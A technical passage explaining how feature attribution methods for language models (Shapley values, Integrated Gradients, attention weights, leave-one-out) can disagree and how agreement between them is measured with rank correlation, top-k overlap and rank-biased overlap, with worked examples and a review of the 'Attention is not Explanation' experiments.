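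The agreement on 1/2 is partly due to the choice of example. With three sentences, any one of which is enough, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each sentence 1/3. The surrogate gives each 1/4, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other two are both absent, which happens in one combination out of four. Replacing xy with x²y also makes Integrated Gradients differ from Shapley values. The two functions are equal at all four combinations of present and absent sentences, so every method that only deletes sentences gives the same scores as before. But the gradient becomes 2 for x and 1 for y, and Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, because gradient methods depend on how the model behaves between "present" and "absent", even though no real passage has these intermediate values.

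Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar split for the function min(x, y), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. If x = 1 and y = 3, Integrated Gradients from zero gives x the whole score of 1, because x alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result. But Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider it misleading to give everything to the smaller input, since both inputs matter. Their method, DeepLIFT, passes differences from a reference input back through the network. Its basic rule also gives the smaller input the whole score, so they add another rule to correct this.

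### Duplicated evidence

The OR case is common in question answering because retrieved documents often repeat the same fact. Suppose the bridge passage had a sixth sentence, "Bern was Maillart's birthplace." Removing sentence 3 or sentence 6 alone might lower the probability of "Bern" only from 0.90 to 0.89, while removing both lowers it to 0.05. Each birthplace sentence then has a leave-one-out score of 0.01. If sentence 1, on the bridge's location, keeps its earlier score of 0.02, it ranks above both of them. With the other sentences kept in place, Shapley values would give sentences 3 and 6 about 1.45 each.

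Shrikumar and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure. They describe a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output and the gradient is zero, so perturbation and gradient methods give both inputs a score of zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives each input 1/2. Whether zero is too low depends on what the score is for. It is the right score if an editor wants to know whether the passage can do without sentence 6, but a bad one if a reader wants to find the evidence behind the answer.

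Scoring the two copies as a group avoids the problem, since removing both at once reveals their joint effect. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can. In the OR example, the surrogate's predictions miss all four true values by 1/4, while one score of 1 for the pair describes the joint effect exactly. Finding the groups is difficult because twenty sentences form 190 pairs, and a fact may occur three times, which would require testing triples as well.

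When features duplicate each other, retraining the model can also change the attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can at once be faithful to each trained model, stable across training runs and complete (ranking every feature). Equally good models may rely on different copies, so a faithful ranking flips between runs. Keeping the ranking stable requires declaring a tie. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the scores of 25 models brought the flips below 1%, but required reporting ties.

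Those results concern the overall importance of features in a dataset, mostly in tables of numbers, so the 68% figure does not apply to sentences in a passage. By the same reasoning, though, if two training runs produce models that use different copies of the birthplace, their attributions ought to differ. For one fixed model, the theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking.

### The same answers from different computations

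Two models can also give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give such models identical scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their counter-example for LRP and DeepLIFT uses two small networks built from the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1 − ReLU(y))

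g = ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(y))

The networks f and g compute different intermediate values when x is below 1, but the outer ReLU then turns both results into zero, so their outputs always match. At x = 3 and y = 1, with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to x and −0.5 to y in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. AttnLRP violated the same requirement on the image classifiers of You and colleagues, where its scores depended on how multiplications were grouped.

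Attention weights violate it too. Suppose sentences 3 and 6 are the two copies in OR, and one attention head reads the birthplace from them. Both sentences supply the same value vector v. One model puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and another puts 0.1 and 0.9. The head outputs v in both models because the weights sum to 1. If one sentence is missing, the other gets all the weight and the output is still v. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the surrogate therefore give the two models identical scores, although their attention weights are reversed.

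The two models would give different outputs if someone changed sentence 6 to name Basel, because the value vectors would no longer match. Two models can also have different attention weights yet give the same output for every possible text. If the next step multiplies a head's output by zero, changing that head's queries moves its attention weights to other words without ever changing the model's output. The head still counts in an average of attention weights over all heads.

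*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) showed that different attention weights can give the same head output when the text is long enough. If a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has numbers, some value vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output. For example, suppose three tokens have the one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, even though the middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second. BERT's heads use value vectors of 64 numbers, so a 512-token input leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

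To fix this, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the three-token example, both lists then become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. On Wikipedia texts, the corrected weights matched the raw ones below 64 tokens and diverged increasingly above that. The correction also removed a peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers. The corrected weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses this drawback with a different correction.

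*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores where the weights come from. A model computes them from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce every alternative list of weights. The objection narrows Brunner and colleagues' result but does not affect the case of the head whose output is multiplied by zero.

Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on what one wants to explain. If the goal is to explain the function from passages to answers, any difference between the attributions for two equivalent models is an artefact. But which copy of the birthplace the model read is a question about the computation, and an implementation-invariant method must give two equivalent models the same attributions even if they read different copies. Attention weights contain some information about which copy was read,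 mixed with differences that have no effect on anything.

### Five choices behind every attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements of this kind to five choices, not all of which arise for every method:

| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a source to be absent | Delete sentence 3, or fill the gap with plausible text |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | An empty passage, or one that already contains sentence 2 |
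| Path | How the input changes on the way from the reference | All sentences together, or one after another |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | Single deletions only, or all combinations |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | The answer's logit, or a difference from a reference |

Changing one choice can reverse a conclusion. In the AND case, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives each sentence 1/2. Starting from (1, 0), where x is already present, it gives x 0 and y the full score of 1. As Sarpong and Commey point out, each result is valid for its own comparison. The path also matters. Integrating from (0, 0) along a path that adds all of x before y gives x 0 and y 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs alike. Shapley values achieve the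 same symmetry by averaging over many paths.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) demonstrates the effect on a trained network. The outcome in its simulated data was a sum of four terms plus noise, and one term was simply a variable with an average of 2. The gradient gave this variable a score of about 1, its coefficient, in every case. For a perfectly fitted model, gradient times input gives the variable's own value, and Integrated Gradients from the average input gives that value minus 2. A case with exactly the average value therefore scores 2 with the first method and zero with the second. The paper concludes that most of the disagreement between methods comes from different ways of measuring an effect, not from differences in quality. The experiment shows that this mechanism exists, but because the data were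 simple and tabular, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement on language models the mechanism explains.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from the same reasoning that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Their rule leaves out the fifth choice, the conservation rule. They advise that, before reporting a disagreement, researchers check that both methods explain the same target score at the same level of detail, compare the methods' value functions and references, and measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. A comparison of token scores for a logit with sentence scores for a log-probability would fail the first check.

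The rule is sensible as a warning but too strict if taken literally. Leave-one-out and Shapley values use different sets of ablations, and with two sources the gap between them has a precise meaning:

LOO(x) − φ(x) = 1/2 × [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]

The bracket measures how much the effect of one sentence depends on the other. The gap is −1/2 in OR and +1/2 in AND, so a negative gap indicates that either sentence can substitute for the other, and a positive gap indicates that they work together. In the original bridge passage, sentence 2 had a leave-one-out score of 0.69 and a Shapley value of 0.60, which is a mild case of AND. Here we can learn something about the model from the disagreement, because we know exactly how the two calculations differ.

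### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) showed that completeness guarantees little, even though it makes the scores account for the full change in output from the reference input. The theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased.

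The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means roughly that the attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. The model must belong to a moderately rich class that includes functions with enough bends, a condition neural networks easily meet. Features must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Its worst-case rate of correctly predicting a rise cannot exceed its worst-case rate of wrongly predicting one.

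An example with a single feature shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models, because each output changes by 1 between reference and input. Yet a small increase in x from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof similarly fixes the behaviour near the input and changes the function elsewhere until that behaviour can no longer be inferred from the attribution.

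Later papers often misstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Integrated Gradients has both, and the theorem is about methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so disagreement is unavoidable, but the theorem does not compare methods. In the one-feature example, every complete method gives a score of 1, and that score does not indicate the direction of change. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead on models that people train in practice.

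Bilodeau and colleagues identify several ways to learn about a model's behaviour that the theorem does not rule out. For a linear model, complete and linear attributions do reveal the behaviour, because its slope is constant. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it correctly predicts the effect of very small changes. In the example, the gradient is 1 for one model and −2 for the other. For larger changes, one can change the feature and rerun the model as many times as needed.

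The theorem is relevant to Integrated Gradients on text because token embeddings are continuous. It does not cover the deletion of whole sentences, which are either present or absent, but the OR and AND cases show the same weakness on a small scale. In both cases each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet removing x loses the answer only in the AND case. A single run without x is enough to tell the two cases apart.

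## Rank correlation and top-k overlap as measures of agreement

Researchers need a numerical measure of how closely an attribution method agrees with attention weights or leave-one-out scores. Comparing the raw scores rarely works, because each method has its own scale. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods, and 24 of them thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Instead, 21 of the 25 looked at which features ranked highest, 19 at whether those features counted for or against the prediction, and 18 at their order. Most measures of agreement therefore compare rankings, either in full or only near the top.

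### Correlation over the whole ranking

Suppose two methods rank the six words of a short question, here called a to f:

| Word | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by method 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank by method 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that both methods put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

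τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Six words form 15 pairs. The methods disagree on four of them (a–b, c–d, c–f and e–f), so τ = (11 − 4)/15 = 7/15, or 0.47. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Krishna and colleagues also use the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, which they call pairwise rank agreement. Here it is 11/15, or 0.73. Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, so it contains the same information as tau but makes agreement look stronger.

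Spearman's rho uses the distance d between a word's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared distances are 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. Because the distances are squared, a word that is four places out lowers ρ as much as sixteen words that are each one place out. The same two rankings give a tau of 0.47 and a rho of 0.66, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

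Both coefficients give disagreements at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as those at the top, which is a serious drawback for long inputs. A passage of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs of tokens. Suppose only five tokens matter, and two methods rank those five identically but order the other 295 at random. Tau will average 0.03, because 97% of the pairs contain only irrelevant tokens. If instead the two rankings are identical except that the top five tokens in one trade places with the next five, tau is 0.999 even though the methods share no tokens in their top five.

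*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which ranks training documents instead of words, rejects Spearman's rho partly for this reason and measures overlap among the top n documents.

### Overlap among the top words

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked words that both methods select. If T₁ and T₂ are the two sets of top words:

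overlap at k = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

Jaccard similarity = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|

The Jaccard form divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words that either method selected. In the example, method 1's top three words are a, b and c, and method 2's are b, a and d. They share two, so the overlap is 2/3 and the Jaccard similarity is 2/4. The overlap changes sharply with k. It is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 2/3 for k = 3.

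Krishna and colleagues define stricter versions of top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both rankings. The top-3 rank agreement here is 0 because a and b have swapped places. Sign agreement counts a shared word only if both methods give it the same sign. If both score b as positive but only method 1 scores a as positive, the top-3 sign agreement is 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires both the position and the sign to match.

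Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids the choice of a single k by averaging the overlap at every depth, with most weight at the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it to compare the results of search engines, whose lists are incomplete and may have only some items in common. With A_d for the overlap at depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

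The persistence p, between 0 and 1, can be read as the probability that someone reading down the list goes on to the next item. The reader sees 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is 2 when p = 0.5 and 5 when p = 0.8. Because the sum is infinite and the lists are finite, researchers usually report an extrapolated score, which assumes that the overlap at the last known depth stays the same at all greater depths. In the example, the overlaps at depths 1 to 6 are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1. Extrapolated RBO is 0.44 at p = 0.5, where the overlap at depth 1 has half the weight, and 0.72 at p = 0.8.

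### What two unrelated rankings would score

Whether 0.72 is high depends on the score expected from two unrelated rankings. The expected top-k overlap of two unrelated rankings of n words is k/n. If method 2 had ordered the six words at random, its top three would have included half of method 1's top three on average, and half of all random orderings would have reached an overlap of at least 2/3. In a passage of 300 tokens, the expected overlap for the top three is 3/300, so an overlap of 2/3 would be remarkable.

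A standard correction subtracts the expected value and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is still 1:

corrected = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) takes this form from the adjusted Rand index, a statistic for comparing clusterings, and applies it to attributions on DNA sequences. The paper measures how much an attribution overlaps a known binding site. Across 268 proteins that bind to DNA, the chance level varied by a factor of 3.6, purely because of the length of the site. In the six-word example, the correction gives:

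| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top-3 Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| RBO, persistence 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
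| RBO, persistence 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The correction makes the values easier to interpret, but the measures still disagree. The same two rankings agree perfectly by top-2 overlap but less than expected by chance by top-1 overlap. Anyone who computed all ten measures and reported only one could support almost any conclusion, so researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results.

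RBO has an unexpectedly high chance level on short lists. When two methods rank the same six words, their overlap is always 1 from depth 6 onward, and those depths carry a third of the weight at a persistence of 0.8. Even a completely reversed ranking scores 0.44. Trinh and colleagues used RBO with a persistence of 0.5 to compare a method's ranking of six text segments before and after they trained the model on the documents behind three of them. Their averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six segments would average about 0.33, so the lowest of these values indicate almost no agreement.

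The formula k/n assumes that an uninformative method is equally likely to rank any token in the top k. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) objects that the network's architecture gives attribution maps a structure whether or not they contain any information about the input. The paper therefore measures the chance level on heart ultrasound images by scoring random maps the same way as real ones. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose heart chambers fill less of the image.

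The top-k tokens from two methods can overlap by more than the k/n expected by chance for reasons unrelated to the question, for example if both methods favour the first tokens of any prompt. One could estimate this effect by comparing method 1's attribution for one question with method 2's attribution for another question of the same length.

### Ties, small scores and signs

Many attributions contain ties, most often at zero, because LIME keeps only K non-zero scores and some other methods set negative scores to zero. Software that needs a strict order may break the ties by position in the text, which creates false agreement. Suppose that, in a text of six words a b c d e f, method 1 gives a non-zero score only to a, and method 2 only to b. Breaking the ties by position gives the rankings a b c d e f and b a c d e f, which have a tau of 13/15, or 0.87.

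A version called tau-b corrects for this. A tied pair adds nothing to C or D, and the denominator changes:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(N₁N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs that each method leaves untied. In this case each method distinguishes five pairs, and the only pair that both distinguish is a–b, on which they disagree. Tau-b is therefore −1/5.

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same inflation in RBO when software broke ties by document number. On search-engine rankings, breaking ties by number instead of at random changed the score by more than rounding to two decimals would in 10% of comparisons. They provide one version of RBO for comparing a ranking with a reference, which averages over all possible orders of the tied items. Another version, for comparing two rankings of equal standing, corrects for the information lost to ties,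 as tau-b does.

Near-zero scores cause much the same trouble as ties, but no formula identifies them. If forty words have scores between 0.001 and 0.002, noise largely determines their order. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal features of an image-generating model, compared predicted influences with measured ones. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was about the same for features that process text (0.76) and features that process images (0.78). Spearman's rho was lower for text (0.56) than for images (0.69). The predictions for text were accurate for the strongest influences, but the order of the weak ones was mostly noise. Reporting both coefficients reveals this pattern. Another option is to treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than the method's variation between runs.

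Researchers must also decide whether to rank a large negative score at the top or the bottom. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute value. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, do the same and give the example of four features with scores of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by absolute value but last by signed value. The tau between the two rankings is −0.33, although both come from the same attribution.

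Ranking by absolute value has the opposite weakness, because it ignores reversed signs. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two attributions that give every feature the same magnitude but differ in sign, with a rho of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

Attention weights have no signs, so comparing them with signed scores means choosing whether to keep the signs. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with the absolute value of the gradient and with the absolute change in the output when a word is left out. A rival answer such as "Zurich" in the bridge passage, which lowers the probability of "Bern", can then rank high in both the attention and leave-one-out lists. If the leave-one-out scores kept their signs, "Zurich" would rank near the bottom of that list, and the agreement would be lower. Either convention is valid, depending on whether the aim is to find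 the words that affected the answer or only those that favoured it.

### Words, tokens and significance tests

A ranking also depends on what counts as one item. Language models split rare words into pieces, so "Salginatobel" might become four tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while "Maillart" stays whole with a score of 0.4. Adding the scores of the pieces gives "Salginatobel" 0.6 and ranks it first. Taking their average (0.15) or maximum (0.2) ranks "Maillart" first. If the pieces aren't merged, they can fill four of the top five places, and two methods that agree on this one word appear to agree on four items. Comparisons between models with different tokenizers need a rule for merging pieces, and both attributions have to follow the same one. With signed scores, the rule also has to specify whether to add the pieces before or after taking absolute values.

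Input length also affects significance tests. For unrelated rankings without ties, the standard deviation of tau is

√[2(2n + 5) / 9n(n − 1)]

For random orderings of six words, tau has a standard deviation of 0.35. About 14% of these orderings have a tau of 0.47 or more, so the example's tau of 0.47 is not significant. With 300 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.039, and a tau of 0.08 is significant at the usual 5% level, even though the two methods order only 54% of pairs the same way and 46% the opposite way. *Attention is not Explanation* found significant correlations more consistently on some of its datasets and attributes this to their longer documents, which were long enough to establish even a weak correlation.

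The test also treats tokens as independent observations, but neighbouring tokens often have similar scores, so the test overstates the evidence. The average per-question tau, reported with its variation across questions, is more informative.

### Choosing k

Researchers have chosen k in several ways, few of which depend on the model. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) list examples that include a k of six for a fraud-detection task, a k of one or two where the researchers had planted a known cue, and selecting every token scoring above 0.1. A fixed threshold selects fewer tokens in long sentences, where individual scores tend to be smaller. Krishna and colleagues set k to 11 for news text, a quarter of the average length.

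Top-k overlap reaches 1 when k equals the number of words, so a fixed k makes methods appear to agree more on short inputs than on long ones. Rank agreement can instead fall as k rises, as Krishna and colleagues found on a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. A simple safeguard is to report agreement at several values of k, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does with the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

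In 2023, Kamp and colleagues proposed setting k separately for each attribution. Their rule selects every local peak, meaning a word that scores above the sentence average and above both neighbouring words. They tested it on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another and highlighted the words that decided their answer. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, of which people highlighted about four. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the six attribution methods included LIME, a version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

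Kamp and colleagues measured agreement by taking each word that at least one method selected, calculating the share of methods that selected it, and averaging those shares. For two methods, the average equals (1 + Jaccard similarity)/2, so it can't fall below 0.5. The six-word example scores 0.75 at k = 3.

With a fixed k, SHAP and LIME agreed most, and every pair with Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the lowest group. Peak selection raised the agreement of those two methods with the others only when compared with a k of 5 or less. For gradient times input, the gain, summed over method pairs, was 0.10 compared with k = 1 but only 0.01 compared with k = 5. For Integrated Gradients, it was never more than 0.04.

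These gains are small, and a larger k may account for much of them. Peak selection picked 7.3 words on average for Integrated Gradients, and pairs with low or medium agreement scored higher at larger k anyway. A comparison corrected for chance would separate the effect of peak selection from that of a larger k. The rule also can't select two neighbouring words, so it would miss one of the two words in "Robert Maillart". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to mark whole phrases. The most useful result is that the number of peaks came close to the number of words that people highlighted, so researchers without human annotations can use it as a starting value for k.

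### Repeated runs of one method

The same measures can also compare repeated runs of one method. Methods that draw random samples produce a slightly different ranking on each run, which limits how well they can agree with anything else. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) found that the rank correlation between repeated Shapley estimates had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens and fell further as texts got longer. According to the paper, this happens because a single word or short phrase can decide the output, and a random sample is more likely to miss it as the number of possible phrases grows. A low tau between Shapley values and attention on a long passage may therefore reflect too few samples.

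In their 2026 study of medical exam questions, Achara and colleagues set thresholds for agreement between repeated attributions. They compared the attributions for one of their models on 20 questions across random seeds and across sets of reference prompts. They required a median Spearman's rho of at least 0.90 and an average overlap of at least 0.75 among the top 20 tokens, or 15 shared tokens.

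The rho of 0.90 applies to the ranking of six prompt sections (the question, four options and the closing answer prefix), not tokens. With six items, swapping two neighbours lowers rho from 1 to 0.94, and the next possible value is 0.89, so a typical pair of runs could differ by at most one such swap. A single set of 1,024 reference prompts with 1,024 samples failed the checks, but the average over three sets passed. Some comparisons shared part of their calculations, which makes passing easier than it would be for fully independent runs.

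Attribution scores can be inaccurate even when their ranking is stable. Achara and colleagues compared results for four artificial questions before and after increasing the number of samples. The median rank correlation was 0.995, so the order of the tokens hardly changed. But the sum of the contributions differed from the total that completeness requires by a median of 0.065, when the tolerance was 0.01. With all-zero embeddings as the reference input, the rank correlation was still 0.98, but the error was 0.64 on a target score that ranges from 0 to 1.

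A ranking can't reveal such errors because it depends only on order. Scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 produce the same ranking as 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03, although the totals are 0.70 and 0.45. Achara and colleagues also ranked tokens by the size of their contributions, so an error in sign would not have changed the order either. Running Integrated Gradients with many more points and higher numerical precision reduced the largest error to about 0.00001 for references matched to each question. They warn that individual scores can still be wrong when the total is correct, because their errors can cancel, so they also compare the signed contributions of repeated runs.

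A stable and numerically accurate ranking can still be unfaithful. Trinh and colleagues point out that a method could score well on consistency by producing the same incorrect ranking every time, and they combine their RBO score with a test of whether the top segments are needed for a correct answer.

Training can also raise agreement between methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on tabular data with a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. The attribution methods did not change, so the increase came entirely from the model. Agreement measured on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

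## What studies of agreement with attention and leave-one-out found

In the late 2010s, researchers often presented the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a model's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if these words are responsible for the output, gradients and leave-one-out scores should also rank them highly, and moving the attention to other words should change the output. Neither prediction held consistently in their experiments. The paper started a dispute about whether attention explains a model's output, and later about whether agreement between methods is a valid test.

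### Rank correlations on question answering

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since largely replaced. It processes the text one token at a time in both directions, so the vector at each position can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer compares these vectors with the question and gives each position a weight. The weighted average of the vectors then determines the answer. Each answer has only one list of weights, so there is no need to choose among heads and layers.

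Jain and Wallace used two sources of questions. The CNN dataset pairs a news article, 761 tokens long on average, with a sentence with a name missing. Anonymous labels replace the names, and the answer is one of the labels in the article. The bAbI tasks are simple stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?" Answering them requires one, two or three supporting sentences. The BiLSTM answered 64% of the CNN questions correctly, and 100%, 65% and 64% of the questions in the three bAbI tasks.

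The table gives the average Kendall's tau per question. The first figure in each cell comes from the published paper and the second from a later revision. The last column is for a simpler model that computes each word's vector without using the other words.

| Data | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
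| bAbI, one fact | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | −0.02 / 0.17 | −0.01 / 0.11 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.24 / 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.76 |

A tau of 0.24 means that attention and the gradient order 62% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings. On all but one of the classification datasets, the average tau between attention and gradients was between 0.31 and 0.49, higher than on any of the question-answering data. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since the model has to pick its answer out of the text in question answering.

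The two versions differ most on the two-fact task, where the model's accuracy was 65% in the published paper and 48% in the revision. They evidently used different trained models. A change in tau from −0.02 to 0.17 is as large as most of the correlations themselves, so the bAbI figures support calling them weak but nothing more precise.

### Why the simpler model agreed better

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's attention fits poorly because it weights vectors that already mix many words, while a heatmap shows the weights as if they belonged to single words. The arithmetic supports them. Let hₜ be the vector at position t, αₜ its attention weight and θ the final weights for the answer, so that the answer's raw score is Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ). Its derivative with respect to word i has two parts:

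Σₜ αₜ ∂(θ · hₜ)/∂xᵢ + Σₜ (∂αₜ/∂xᵢ)(θ · hₜ)

In the simpler model, word i affects only its own vector, so the first part shrinks to αᵢ ∂(θ · hᵢ)/∂xᵢ, which has the attention weight as a factor. Removing the word changes the score by

[αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)] × θ · (hᵢ − c)

where c is the original weighted average. The attention weight is again a factor, so a fairly high correlation is built into the model. In a BiLSTM, word i can also reach the answer through the vectors of its neighbours, whatever its own weight. The simpler model is no practical way out, because its accuracy on the question-answering tasks was markedly worse.

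One objection to the gradient figures is that Jain and Wallace stopped the gradient at the attention layer, which drops the second part of the formula. The gradient therefore leaves out any effect a word has by drawing attention to another word, as "born" might draw attention to "Bern". They defend this as the natural choice because it measures a word's effect while the attention stays as the heatmap shows it. Their better argument is that leave-one-out reruns the whole model, including attention, and its correlations with attention are about as low, so stopping the gradient can't be the main reason for the weak agreement.

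Another objection is that the order of the many irrelevant words is mostly noise, which lowers tau. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) calls the resulting correlations misleading and uses Pearson correlation instead. Its modified LSTM raised the correlation between attention and gradients by an average of 65% over an ordinary LSTM. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should have affected all comparisons equally, yet the average tau between gradients and leave-one-out scores was 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the average between either and attention. This reply is fair but incomplete, since gradients and leave-one-out scores could both reflect a real order among the minor words that attention does not. Jain and Wallace leave open whether attention agrees with the other scores on the top few words.

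The choice of measure affects how much agreement a study finds. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compares attention with mutual information, which measures how much a position's vector reveals about the output, and reports an average tau of 0.92 for a BiLSTM with the same type of attention. But this tau gives extra weight to positions with high attention, and it is calculated from averages over the whole test set, such as the average largest weight and the average second largest. The result shows that large weights tend to fall on informative vectors, but it is of little use for finding which words mattered for one particular answer.

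### Shuffled and adversarial attention

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one test, they randomly shuffled the weights across positions 100 times per example and recorded the median change in the output. For a negative film review with the highest weight on "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. Shuffling also barely changed the output in many other examples with one large weight.

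In the other test, an optimizer searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output nearly the same. The output probabilities could change by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without affecting the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words.

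The two question-answering examples in their appendix are less dramatic. In the story "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", the adversarial attention for "Where is Sandra?" moves from one "garden" to the other. In a CNN article about a minister who noticed a camera in a shop's changing room, it moves from one mention of the minister to a later one. In each example, the original and adversarial heatmaps highlight the correct answer in different places. This is again the problem of duplicated evidence, and the difference matters only to someone who wants to know which sentence the model used.

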